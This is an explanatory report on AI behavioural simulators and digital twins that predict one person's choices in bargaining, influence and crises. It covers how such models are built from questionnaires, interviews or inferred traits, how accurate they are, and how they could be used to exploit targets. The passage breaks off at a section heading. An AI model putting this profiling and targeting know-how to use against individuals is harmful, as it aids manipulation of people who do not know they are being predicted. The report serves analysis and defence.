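# AI models that predict individual people's strategic choices: misuse in negotiation, influence and conflict, and the proposed safeguards

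## What does it mean to predict one person's strategic choices?

Some developers build AI models to predict what a particular person will do when her interests conflict with someone else's, such as whether she will concede, disclose information, escalate or withdraw. They offer the models for analysing negotiations, defending people against manipulation and anticipating how others will act. Someone can also use the predictions to exploit the person they describe.

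The sale of a used van is a simple example. The owner asks €10,000, but a dealer has already offered her €8,000, and she would take any price above that if she had no better offer. Negotiators call the €8,000 her reservation value, the worst deal she would still accept. *What is Reservation Price*, a guide from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, links this value to a person's best alternative if the talks fail, which here is the dealer's offer.

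A private buyer would pay up to €10,000. If he offers €9,000, the seller will certainly accept and he gains €1,000. An offer of €8,100 gains him €1,900 if she accepts and nothing if she refuses. The lower offer earns him more on average only if her chance of accepting it exceeds 1,000/1,900, or about 53%. His best response, meaning the choice that does best against what he expects the other side to do, therefore depends on a forecast of her behaviour as well as on her reservation value. She may refuse €8,100 even though it beats the dealer's price, because she expects him to raise his offer. Her decision is a strategic choice, meaning that its outcome also depends on what other people decide.

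The buyer could get his forecast from a behavioural simulator, an AI model that outputs what a person or group would probably choose in a described situation. A simulator that draws on data about one identified individual is a digital twin, and the person whose choices it predicts is the target. The data may include a trait profile, which is a list of scores for psychological characteristics such as impulsivity or agreeableness. In persona prompting, the user describes the target to a general language model and asks it to answer as the target would. In fine-tuning, a developer trains an existing model further on examples of the task. Yellin, Ezra and colleagues (2026) made their Large Behavioral Model this way in *Decoding the Human Factor*.

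### Most people, one person, and oneself

"Predicting behaviour" can mean forecasting what most people do or what one identified person does, and people often confuse both with choosing well oneself. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests used to compare 20 language models, distinguishes the three using *y* for a choice, *c* for the situation and *x* for the characteristics of the person choosing. A forecast about the population estimates p(*y* | *c*), the share of people who make each choice in that situation. A forecast about an individual estimates p(*y* | *x*, *c*), the probability that a person with those characteristics makes each choice in that situation. To choose well, a model picks the *y* that best serves its own goal, given what the others are doing, without imitating anybody.

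The van buyer can use all of these, in different ways. Suppose 40% of sellers accept offers as low as €8,100. At that rate the low offer earns him €760 on average, so he should offer €9,000 instead. If a reliable simulator puts this seller's chance of accepting at 80%, the low offer earns him €1,520 on average and he should switch to it. If she accepts, she gets €900 less than she would have from the higher offer. Working out which offer pays better is part of choosing well, which is separate from forecasting. Misuse against a person depends on the individual forecast, because it lets the user treat her differently from everyone else.

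A model that does well at one of these tasks may do poorly at another. When Huang and colleagues compared 20 models, Centaur-70B, which its developers fine-tuned on psychology experiments, came second at matching the spread of human answers but eighteenth at predicting each person's answers. Huang's team then fine-tuned two other models on nearly 650,000 pieces of behavioural data, which improved their match to the population by 46% to 63% but their individual predictions by only 4% to 12%.

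To test how well the models choose, the researchers entered them in recorded rounds of the Beauty Contest, a game in which each player names a number from 0 to 100 and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the group's average wins. The best models won 17% of their sessions against the recorded human choices. GPT 5.6 Sol, which had the highest accuracy on two of the three survey-prediction tasks, won 10%.

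Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Human Agency Under Predictive Insight*, a commentary from the US National Defense University, take Centaur as evidence that human choice has a regular structure which AI can model "with extraordinary precision". That may hold for people in the aggregate, but Centaur's eighteenth place is a reason not to apply it to a named person. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) cites a similar gap for digital twins. On material unlike anything in their source data, the twins' answers drifted towards the population average and correlated only about 0.20 with those of the people they represented, which accounts for about 4% of the variation between people.

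The drift towards the average makes a simulator less useful for misuse. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the leading general-purpose models reproduced only 53% to 70% of the spread in human answers. If a simulator treats the van seller as a typical seller, the buyer learns nothing from it that he couldn't learn from a survey. He needs it to predict where she departs from the norm, and a model pulled towards the average gets those cases wrong.

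Some newer work trains models to predict individuals and populations as separate goals. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, report that their model Chiron predicted individual answers correctly 50% of the time across 29 domains, compared with 39% to 42% for leading general models. Most of those domains are questionnaires and personal writing, which involve no opponent, so the result is little evidence of how well Chiron would predict choices in bargaining or crises.

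### Accuracy and balanced accuracy

A score such as 50% means little without knowing how often a simple guess would be right. If 100 people answer a question with five possible answers and 45 of them choose the same one, someone who guesses that answer for everyone will be right 45% of the time without learning anything about any individual.

Balanced accuracy removes this credit. The *balanced_accuracy_score* page in the documentation for scikit-learn, a widely used software library, defines it as the average of the recall on each class. Here the classes are the five answers, and the recall for each is the share of the people who gave that answer for whom the model predicted it. The table compares the constant guess with an invented model that has learned something about the individuals.

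| Answer | People who chose it | Correct if one always guesses A | Correct for the invented model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 45 (100%) | 36 (80%) |
| B | 25 | 0 (0%) | 10 (40%) |
| C | 15 | 0 (0%) | 3 (20%) |
| D | 10 | 0 (0%) | 1 (10%) |
| E | 5 | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |
| **Accuracy** | | **45%** | **50%** |
| **Balanced accuracy** | | **20%** | **30%** |

With five options, any method of guessing that ignores the person has an expected balanced accuracy of 20%. Someone who names each answer with a fixed probability will, on average, be right about that same fraction of the people who gave it. The five probabilities add up to 100%, so their average, which is the balanced accuracy, is always 20%. Only a score above 20% shows that a model distinguishes between people.

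Accuracy and balanced accuracy can give very different impressions of the same result. Given only five personality scores per person, the Large Behavioral Model predicted mostly five-way choices with 48% accuracy and 31% balanced accuracy. The same language model before fine-tuning scored 42% and 24%. Its 42% accuracy looks like twice the rate of blind chance, but its balanced accuracy is barely better than that of always guessing the same option.

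This matters more when the important answer is rare. If a leader escalates on one day in a hundred, a program that outputs "no escalation" every day is 99% accurate but misses the escalation. Its balanced accuracy is 50%, the level of chance for two options. Balanced accuracy also has a limit, because it weighs every answer equally and users seldom do. The van buyer cares about the price, so a model that is accurate only on questions unrelated to price is of no use to him.

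### What the predictions are for

Yellin and colleagues list strategic foresight, negotiation analysis and cognitive security among the applications of their model. Strategic foresight is the systematic study of how others may act and how events may unfold, which organisations use to prepare decisions. *Futures & Foresight*, a guide from the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation (OPSI), sharply distinguishes foresight from prediction. It holds that forecasts are poorly suited to volatile and ambiguous situations, and that foresight should challenge an organisation's assumptions without estimating how likely each future is. However, its list of methods includes war gaming, and players could face a simulated opponent in a war game without treating its moves as a forecast.

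Cognitive security is the protection of people's judgement and decisions from deliberate manipulation. In *Smoke and Mirrors*, a brief for the European Union Institute for Security Studies, Catena, Ditrych and Kovalčíková (2025) describe it as a recent concept that grew out of NATO's thinking on "cognitive warfare" but focuses on defence.

Individual prediction is dual-use, meaning people can use it for both beneficial and harmful ends. It is strongly dual-use because well-meaning and hostile users want the same output.

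In a negotiation, the model's prediction might be the lowest offer a particular person will accept. A mediator can use it to help two parties agree on a price before they give up on a deal that would have suited both, but an employer can use it to offer a job applicant the least she will take.

In influence, a model might predict which approach would lead a particular official to disclose something she should keep to herself. Her security staff could use that prediction to rehearse the approach with her, but the people behind an influence operation (an organised and usually concealed effort to change what people believe or do) could use it to target her. Catena and colleagues warn that hostile states can mine social media and location data to design campaigns around psychological weaknesses, and they list psychometric profiling among the tools. They do not measure how much the profiling adds,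 and they acknowledge that the full cognitive impact of these technologies is still poorly understood.

In an international crisis, a model would forecast whether a given leader will back down. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025), a joint study by an American think tank and the UK's Alan Turing Institute, argues that better warning would give governments more time to pre-empt a crisis or prepare for it. A government planning to seize territory could use the same forecast to choose a neighbour whose leader is forecast to yield.

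### From a prediction to a harm

A prediction can lead to harm only if the user has data on the target, a model that is right often enough and a way to act on the prediction, and if the target does not adapt. A safeguard can therefore work by preventing any one of these conditions. Privacy law mainly limits the data a user can get. Under structured access, people can use the model only through a controlled service, which limits who asks, what they ask and what they get back.

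Data on individuals is harder to get than the published results suggest. The volunteers in Yellin and colleagues' study completed 20 psychological questionnaires. A van seller will not do that for a buyer, who has to infer her traits from what she has written or done. Ye and colleagues found that Chiron's inferences from people's writing had an average correlation of 0.39 with those people's own reports, against 0.32 to 0.35 for general models. Such inferences are better than nothing but much less informative than a questionnaire. There is more material on political leaders, but also more deception. Balakrishnan and colleagues consider modelling individuals' decisions one of the two main obstacles to forecasting geopolitical events with AI, because leaders can be impulsive or opportunistic and their intentions are hard to deduce even from good classified intelligence. They still think that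 digital twins of leaders "could get us very close".

How often a model must be right depends on the stakes. The van buyer needed a 53% chance that the seller would accept. Suppose a government would gain 1 unit if its rival gave way to a demand and lose 20 if the rival fought. The demand is worth making only if the chance that the rival will give way is above 20/21, or about 95%. A model good enough for negotiating a price can therefore be far too unreliable for deciding whether to risk war. A government that trusts it anyway does a different kind of harm, by acting on a wrong prediction.

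The user must also be able to create the situation that the model describes. The buyer can do this easily by naming a price. An influence operator needs a channel to the target and a message that she will read and believe, and can't get either from a forecast that she acts rashly under pressure.

Strategic prediction differs from most other forecasting because the target can react to being predicted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* contrasts kicking a rock down a hill with kicking a person, since only the person may try to thwart the kick. It also describes a fugitive who must choose between three bridges while an armed pursuer waits at one of them. One bridge is otherwise safe, falling rocks make the second fatal 10% of the time, and cobras make the third fatal 20% of the time. The pursuer can work out any reason the fugitive finds for preferring one bridge. The Stanford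 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) gives the standard remedy, which is that if an opponent would benefit from predicting a player's choice, she should randomise so that even she cannot predict it.

If fugitive and pursuer both choose bridges at random in the best proportions, the fugitive survives about 60% of the time, whereas a pursuer who could predict her bridge would catch her every time. To get this protection, she must take the cobra bridge, the most dangerous of the three, on more than a third of her crossings. She must also know that somebody is trying to predict her. The van seller is probably unaware of being predicted, which gives a hostile user good reason to keep the model secret.

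People do not always adapt in their own favour. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) describes an experiment on Newcomb's paradox, in which a participant takes either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one that holds a small sure sum. The closed box holds a large sum only if a predictor, here an AI, expected her to take it alone. The 201 participants played five rounds and were told the AI's prediction after each one. When the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, its accuracy rose over the rounds, although the AI had not changed. This was partly because someone who keeps finding the closed box empty does better to take both. Someone who saw only the accuracy scores would have concluded that the AI was learning to predict people better.

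## How is a model of one person's choices built?

Building a digital twin requires a record of the person, such as test scores, past decisions or writing. The Large Behavioral Model, developed by Yellin and colleagues at OMGene AI Lab, starts from test scores. They published sample prompts and detailed results, so readers can check how much the scores contribute to its predictions.

### From questionnaires to a trained model

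The design calls for 2,500 volunteers, who each complete 20 questionnaires containing 421 questions in total. One questionnaire measures the Big Five, the most widely used set of personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and anger). Others cover impulsivity, distress at uncertainty, leadership style and memories of one's parents. Several are clinical screening tools for problems such as post-traumatic stress and harmful drinking. A short "lie scale" flags volunteers who describe themselves as implausibly virtuous.

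The developers condense the answers into 74 traits. They express each Big Five score as the number of standard deviations above or below the population average and add a verbal label. A score within one standard deviation of the average is "normal", and a score more than two standard deviations above it is "very high".

The volunteers also respond to 55 scenarios. In some, they recall a real event, such as a time when colleagues pressed them to break a rule, and others are hypothetical. Each scenario includes multiple-choice questions about what the volunteer did or would do.

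From this material the model learns to estimate

P(*y* | *s*, *t*ᵤ)

where *u* stands for one volunteer, *t*ᵤ for her trait profile, *s* for the scenario and *y* for one of the possible answers. This is the individual forecast from the previous section in different letters. It has no separate term for the other side. In a negotiation, the opponent's position and likely reactions would have to be part of the wording of *s*.

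One sample prompt describes a 36-year-old man with low extraversion, low agreeableness and high conscientiousness. He was asked to recall a time in the past year when others pressed him to take a shortcut that broke the rules. The prompt includes some of his answers: his manager wanted work that was not up to code and would fail inspection, the pressure to agree was high, and he clearly understood that it was a violation. The model must then predict what he said he decided to do and why. For the decision, the options are refusing, compromising, complying fully, taking the matter to a third party and withdrawing.

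The developers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a language model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. Parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine the model's output, and fine-tuning changes them step by step to make the answer each volunteer actually gave more probable. A model of this size can run on a single graphics card, so the main expense is the volunteers' data.

### What longer profiles seem to add

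Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a general model from Anthropic, reached 46% accuracy and 31% balanced accuracy with only the Big Five traits in its prompt. The fine-tuned model reached 48% and 31%, a difference well within the margin of error. Fine-tuning made a small model about as accurate as a much more capable one.

The gap opened when the researchers added traits.

| Traits in the profile | Large Behavioral Model | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 8B before fine-tuning |
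|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 46% | 43% |
| 10 | 56% | 47% | 42% |
| 20 | 62% | 46% | 43% |
| 40 | 62% | 47% | 43% |
| 74 | 63% | 47% | 43% |

For the longer profiles, Yellin and colleagues report macro-F1, a measure that gives rare answers the same weight as common ones and penalises false alarms. The fine-tuned model's macro-F1 rose from 0.26 with five traits to 0.46 with 20, while Claude's stayed at about 0.25. The fine-tuned model was therefore doing more than guessing the common answers more often.

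At 20 traits, the 95% confidence intervals are 59% to 66% for the fine-tuned model and 43% to 49% for Claude. The researchers computed them by resampling the volunteers, so the intervals show how much the result depends on which people took part, but not on which scenarios the researchers chose.

Yellin and colleagues conclude that prompted models reach a "complexity ceiling" and that only fine-tuned models can make use of a dense profile. The general models in the comparison all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones might do better. Prompted models' scores can also vary for reasons unrelated to profile length. Grok 4, a general model from xAI, scored 45% with the Big Five in one of the paper's comparisons and 37% with five traits in another, although the other models' scores hardly differed between the two.

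### Would the gain carry over to a stranger?

Yellin and colleagues tested the model on scenarios that they had left out of its training, but they do not report leaving out any people. If the same volunteers appear in both the training data and the test, the model has already been trained on their answers to other scenarios, and a long profile can be enough to identify each volunteer. Suppose one volunteer gave in to pressure in most of the training scenarios. A model that has linked her combination of 20 scores with giving in can predict that she will do so again, without having learned how resilience or impulsivity affects anyone else.

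Five scores could also single people out. Each Big Five score adds up the answers to 12 questions, each with five possible answers. That allows 49 different totals per trait and about 282 million combinations across five traits. Many volunteers will still have similar scores on the five traits, but each added trait makes them easier to tell apart and easier for the model to memorise.

Accuracy levels off at 20 traits, which fits both readings equally well. Twenty traits may be enough to make every volunteer recognisable, or the first 20 may carry most of the useful information, which would fit the developers' reading. Retraining the model with some volunteers left out entirely would help to decide between the two. Another test would be to replace each profile with random numbers unique to that volunteer, because any rise in accuracy could then come only from recognition. Outsiders can't run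 either test because the dataset is proprietary.

If the extra traits improve predictions only by helping the model recognize the volunteers, they would not help the van buyer in the earlier example, because the seller was not one of the volunteers. An employer whose staff had all answered the scenarios could still use the model against them.

Another weakness of the sample prompts is that the volunteer's own account can reveal the answer. The 36-year-old says that refusing would have created significant friction, while the action he chose caused only mild, temporary discomfort in the relationship. A reader who knows nothing about his personality can infer that he probably didn't refuse. The same prompt even includes an earlier request to describe "the rule you chose to break".

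In a second sample, a 22-year-old has to decide whether to admit a mistake to his manager. The prompt includes a question about what information he "chose to conceal", and the model must predict whether he disclosed it. A volunteer's answer to that question can reveal what he chose, though the wording alone doesn't, since volunteers who did disclose were presumably asked the same question.

Such clues are of little use to a model that has not learned to interpret them. Llama received the same accounts before fine-tuning and scored only 43%. Fine-tuning could teach it which remarks go with which choices, and this might explain part of its improvement with five traits. But it poorly explains the rise from 48% to 62% if the account stayed the same while the profile grew. Testing the model with only the account, and then with only the profile, would show how much each contributes. The van buyer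 would have at most the profile, because he needs his forecast before the seller decides.

Yellin and colleagues also acknowledge that their sample was limited mostly to English speakers in the United States, with a smaller Hebrew-speaking group in Israel. They add that what people remember doing, or expect to do, may differ from what they do when something is at stake.

### Other routes and what they need

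Persona prompting requires no training. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) tested it on Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from psychological experiments that includes details about each participant. A short interview inserted before each transcript gave the model facts such as the participant's age. The interviews had only a minor effect on how well the models predicted that individual's behaviour, although earlier studies had found that personas make a model's answers resemble those of a population.

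*Pay What LLM Wants* (2025) reached a similar result when it had models predict the economic decisions of 522 real people from their profiles. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised the accuracy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on one question from about 16% to 20%. But the examples mostly lowered accuracy over the whole series of decisions, in one comparison from 4.0% to 1.7%.

Persona prompting may work better when the description bears directly on the decision. *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (2026) describes a system that received people's own statements about how careful they are with their information and matched up to 88% of their decisions about app permissions. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how often people refuse permission. The same review cites a study in which a record of a person's earlier decisions clearly improved predictions of how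 that person would want a household robot to act. The agents built from long interviews, covered in the next section, also use richer material than a list of traits.

Other developers fine-tune models on broader data than OMGene's. *Be.FM* (2025) presents an open family of models trained on surveys, experiments, observations of behaviour and research literature. The paper also uses the models in reverse, to infer a person's characteristics from what she did.

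Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, start from past choices without changing the language model. They use a list of numbers, called a type vector, to describe an imaginary player to GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, which then plays economic games as that player. For instance, the vector (2, 4) can stand for altruism 2 out of 5 and risk aversion 4 out of 5. Five traits with five levels each give 5⁵ = 3,125 possible players, and the researchers collected ten choices from each of them in ten game roles. One role is the responder in the ultimatum game, who can accept a proposed split of money or reject it and leave both players with nothing.

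The researchers model a real person by searching for the imaginary player whose choices are closest to that person's across all the games the person has played. They modeled 1,734 people who had played at least five roles, mostly in classrooms and often without real money. For 448 of them, about a quarter, even the closest imaginary player's choices differed from the person's by an average of more than 10% of the range of possible choices.

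The researchers also fitted each person's vector on all but one of her games and used it to predict her choice in the remaining game. The average error was 1.11 times that of a machine-learning model trained on how other people had played that game, compared with 1.43 times for copying the choice of a randomly selected person.

A random person's choice is an easy benchmark to beat. When the score is the average distance from the truth, always guessing the population's median choice does at least as well as copying someone at random, and usually better. If choices followed a bell curve, the random copy would have about 1.41 times the error of this constant guess, which would then score about 1.01 and beat the type vectors. Real choices cluster at certain values, so the true figure will differ from game to game. A constant guess also requires data on how others play the game, which type vectors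 don't need. However, the type vectors' score of 1.11 is optimistic, because Jackson and colleagues used the number of traits that turned out best for each game.

A close match also reveals less about a person's character than the trait names suggest. The researchers repeated the matching with traits unrelated to the games, such as a liking for the colour orange or the amount of milk in one's coffee. Even one such trait produced a better fit than no description, because changing its level varied the model's choices and so provided more sets of choices to compare with the person's. The economic traits fitted better than the unrelated ones, but a person whose best match is "altruism 2" is not necessarily selfish.

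Yeh, Cadigan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpolative Decoding*, tried to imitate a person by blending two prompts. A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The researchers, who work at the institute SRI with funding from the US defence research agency DARPA, run the model with two opposed prompts, A and B, and combine the probabilities:

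P′(*t*) = (λP_A(*t*) + (1 − λ)P_B(*t*)) / Z

Here *t* is a token, P_A(*t*) and P_B(*t*) are its probabilities under the two prompts, λ is the weight of prompt A, and Z scales the results so that they add up to 1. If a token has a probability of 0.6 under A and 0.2 under B, equal weights give it 0.4. A second version exaggerates the difference between the prompts. To model a person, the researchers look for the λ that makes the person's recorded moves most probable.

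Yeh and colleagues tested this on one player of Pandemic, a cooperative board game, over 5 games and 25 turns. Prompt A contained tactical reports, and prompt B contained the conversation with the other player. They scored each blend by its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely moves the model is choosing between. When the model ranked a shortlist of five moves, random guessing would score 5. The best blend lowered perplexity from 5.00 to 4.84 with the larger of two models. The smaller model's perplexity fell from 5.31 to 4.93, but this was at λ = 1, where the formula leaves only the tactical prompt and should change nothing. Differences of this size are probably noise. The method also failed to identify the player's actual move in most cases. Yeh and colleagues call these results preliminary, and nothing in the results suggests that the method would work on a negotiator.

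The table sets out what each route requires.

| Route | What the user needs about the target | Preparation | Work for each further target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on trait profiles | Scores on many questionnaires | Data from a large group of volunteers, then training | The target answers up to 421 questions |
| Persona prompting | A description, statements or earlier decisions | None | Someone writes the description |
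| Type vectors | Choices in several games | 312,500 model answers for the full set of players and roles | A comparison with the stored answers |
| Blended prompts | A log of moves in one setting | Two opposed prompts and a model that reveals token probabilities | A new search for λ |

Once the stored answers exist, type vectors need the least computation per person, so they would suit someone who wants to model thousands of people, such as the users of a gaming or trading platform. Producing those answers took so much computation that Jackson and colleagues cut the number of levels from five to three when they compared other sets of traits.

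### A target who never took a test

A user who has no questionnaire results has to infer the target's traits from what she has written or said, as the van buyer would. Researchers measure the quality of such inferences by their correlation with people's own reports of their traits, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

Early attempts to infer personality from text had modest results. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 inferred Big Five traits from Facebook posts with an average correlation of 0.29. *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits* (Piastra and Catellani, 2025) reported correlations of about 0.25 to 0.40 from written text. According to the summary in *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), the model's reported confidence was a poor indicator of its accuracy.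 A user would therefore struggle to tell which inferences were accurate.

Speech is not necessarily more revealing. In *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) gave four models transcripts of interviews in which 518 American adults discussed recent emotional and social experiences. No correlation between the models' personality scores and the participants' own scores exceeded 0.27. On a scale from 1 to 5, the models were generally off by more than one point for every trait except openness. When the researchers sorted people into low, moderate and high groups, the models placed between 23% and 49% of them correctly, which was hardly better than guessing after correcting for chance agreement. The models did little better with the full interview, which averaged about 3,000 words, than with only part of it.

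One of the models gave nearly the same trait scores when the researchers repeated the test on the same transcripts. A user who runs an inference several times may therefore mistake a repeated error for a confirmed result.

Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data*, fine-tuned language models on the same interviews. The highest correlation for Llama 3.1 8B, the base of the Large Behavioral Model, was 0.16, and several of its correlations were negative. A smaller language model did best, with a correlation of 0.26 for openness. The researchers note that the dataset may be too small for training large models.

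These results may understate how well models can infer personality from interviews. The comparison scores came from a ten-question questionnaire with only two questions per trait, which limits how high any correlation can be. In the benchmark of four models, the researchers also removed punctuation and common words such as "not" and "I" from the transcripts, which can carry information about personality.

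Language models inferred more about people in 2026 studies that used richer material. In *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026) asked 108 people to talk for about a minute a day, usually for two weeks, about the most significant event of their day. Six language models rated the transcripts for problematic tendencies such as disinhibition and antagonism. The models' averaged ratings correlated 0.42 with participants' own reports. The correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.61 and were highest for negative emotions. Participants filled in their reports on the same days they recorded the diaries, so both measures reflected the same events. Posts written years before a negotiation would probably be less useful for predicting how someone will behave in it.

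*Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models inferred Big Five traits from diaries and spoken thoughts about as well as, or better than, established benchmarks, including how closely other people's ratings of a person agree with that person's own. The University of Michigan's *Say what’s on your mind, and AI can tell* presents this as AI often outperforming friends and family, but notes that the study of more than 160 people did not test the models against friends and family directly.

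*Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Chawota, Speer and colleagues, 2026) found that answers to questions designed to elicit a particular trait allowed better inferences than answers to generic questions. An employer who can choose interview questions therefore has an advantage over a stranger who can only collect someone's posts. The paper also found that fine-tuned models scored the answers more accurately than models given only a prompt.

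Correlations imply error rates if trait scores roughly follow a bell curve. A user who guesses at random whether the target is above or below average on a trait will be wrong half the time. With a correlation of 0.27, the best in the interview study, the user will be wrong about 41% of the time. The error rate is about 36% with a correlation of 0.42, the average in the diary study, and still 29% with the highest figure, 0.61.

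Predicting a choice from an inferred trait adds further error. Suppose agreeableness, properly measured, correlates at 0.3 with making concessions, and a model's estimate of agreeableness from text correlates at 0.4 with the measured trait. If the text contains no other information about concessions, the estimate correlates at only 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 with making them, which accounts for less than 2% of the differences between people in how they concede.

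A user who relies on text also cannot easily supply the long profiles that the Large Behavioral Model did best with. The studies above inferred the Big Five or a few clinical tendencies, but a 20-trait profile also needs scores for traits such as resilience and intolerance of uncertainty. Given only Big Five scores, which came from a real questionnaire, the model did no better than Claude with a prompt. A user who has some of the target's past decisions may do better to work from those instead of traits. Political leaders rarely take personality tests for outsiders, but researchers can use profiles compiled by experts, which a later section discusses.

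## How often are such models right about a particular person?

The best-known accuracy figure for digital twins is 85%, from an experiment published in 2024. The twins matched people's answers only 69% of the time. The 85% is their normalised accuracy, which is that rate divided by the rate at which people repeated their own answers when researchers asked them again.

Suppose a woman answers 100 survey questions and, when asked them again two weeks later, repeats 80 of her answers. If a model matches 68 of her first answers, its normalised accuracy is 68/80, or 0.85, even though it got 32 questions wrong. Dividing by 80 allows for questions on which she has no settled view, since no model could be expected to predict answers that she changes within two weeks.

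Normalised accuracy can overstate how well a model predicts people's answers. If people answer a yes-or-no question by tossing a coin, they repeat their previous answer half the time. A model that also tosses a coin matches them half the time and gets a perfect score of 1.0. The score can also exceed 1. Someone who has an 80% chance of answering yes each time repeats her answer only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A model that always predicts yes is right 80% of the time, so it scores 1.18 (0.80 / 0.68).

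The division also doesn't help someone who wants to act on the prediction. If the seller unexpectedly refuses, the van buyer gains nothing, whether the model was wrong about her or she changed her mind, so he needs the raw hit rate.

### What a two-hour interview adds

The 85% figure comes from *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 1,052 Americans, chosen to resemble the country's population, and an AI interviewer talked with each for about two hours about their lives and views. The researchers built each person's twin by persona prompting, with the whole transcript as the description. The participants took the same tests as their twins, and took them again two weeks later.

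One test used 177 questions from the General Social Survey, an American survey of attitudes and behaviour. The twins chose the participant's answer 68.85% of the time, while participants repeated their own answers 81.25% of the time. Twins given only the participant's age, gender, race and political ideology are a fairer baseline than blind guessing, which would score 27%. Their normalised accuracy, which adjusts for how often participants repeated their own answers, was 0.71. This implies that they were right about 58% of the time, so the interview added about 11 correct answers per 100.

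Participants also played five economic games for real money. In one, the dictator game, a player divides a sum with someone who has no say. In another, players decide how much to put into a shared pot. These games are closer to a negotiation than a survey is, and the interviews gave no clear advantage in predicting them. The interview-based twins' choices correlated 0.66 with the participants', but their average error did not differ significantly from that of twins given only demographic facts. The researchers computed the correlation for each person across her five choices, so a twin can score well just by reproducing how people's choices generally differ from one game to the next.

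In 2026 Park and colleagues revised the paper, retitled it *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, and simulated the same people with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. In a check on 200 participants, simulations built from both interviews and survey answers matched the person's answers on 73% of the General Social Survey questions. Simulations built from only demographic facts matched on 61%, and the participants repeated their own answers on 80%.

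The newer model did not solve the games. The table shows the average error on a scale where 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is an error as large as the full range of possible choices.

| Source of the prediction | Average error in the five games |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.39 |
| Twin with interview and survey answers | 0.29 |
| Twin with interview only | 0.28 |
| The average choice, guessed for everyone | 0.28 |
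| Twin with demographic facts only | 0.27 |
| Model fine-tuned on interviews and surveys | 0.24 |
| The participants' own repeated choices | 0.21 |

An AI twin built from a two-hour interview with a person predicted their choices no better than a guess that ignored who they were. The fine-tuned model seems to do better, but it predicted the same choice for nearly everyone. Doing so can beat guessing the mean choice, because the median is the single guess with the smallest average absolute error. Park and colleagues attribute the twins' failure to "hyper-rationality", a tendency to pick whichever choice earns the most money.

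What people say in interviews may explain why the interviews help predict their survey answers but not their choices in games. The interviews state the answer to about one survey question in ten and give grounds to infer the answer to about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no workplace supervisor. People's life stories probably give fewer clues about how they would divide money with a stranger.

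Much less than two hours of talk may be enough to predict a person's survey answers. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. But the remaining passages still covered many subjects, unlike a short conversation on one subject.

### Twins compared with stereotypes

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested digital twins on mostly new material. They gave GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, cognitive ability, economic preferences and other subjects, then invited the same people back for 19 new studies. They compared the 1,784 people who took part with their twins on 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job.

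Accuracy here depends on how close each twin's answer was to the person's. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by a sixth of the range and scores 0.833. For each outcome, the researchers also computed a correlation across people, which shows whether people who gave higher answers had twins that also gave higher answers.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation |
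|---|---|---|
| More than 500 of the person's answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The 500 answers did not make the twins' predictions measurably more accurate than a demographic stereotype, but they helped the twins rank people relative to one another. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with two people who answer 2 and 4. Twins given only demographic facts might predict 3 for both, while full twins might predict 3 and 5. Both pairs of predictions are off by one point on average, but only the full twins put the two people in the right order.

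The van buyer needs to predict the level, because he has to know whether this seller will take €8,100. Someone running an influence operation may need only the order, to pick the most receptive people from a long list. A correlation of 0.197 helps a little with such ranking. If the answers follow bell curves, it puts a person on the correct side of the average about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

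Peng and colleagues got similar results when they tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 that they had fine-tuned on the original answers. The highest correlation in these tests was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with its randomness set to zero.

The twins were most accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. An influence operation aimed at people with extreme views would therefore rely on some of the least accurate twins. The twins' answers varied less than people's answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were also closer to the answers of the model given no information about the person than to the person's own answers.

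Park and colleagues' 2026 twins did better on this last point, agreeing with the person on 73% of the survey questions and with the uninformed model on 64%. The newer model and the interviews may both have helped. But the General Social Survey is also well known, and Peng and colleagues warn that such material may have been in language models' training data. Their own twins showed a strong default effect (the tendency to stick with a preselected option) in a classic experiment but not in a new version of it.

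### Centaur and its critics

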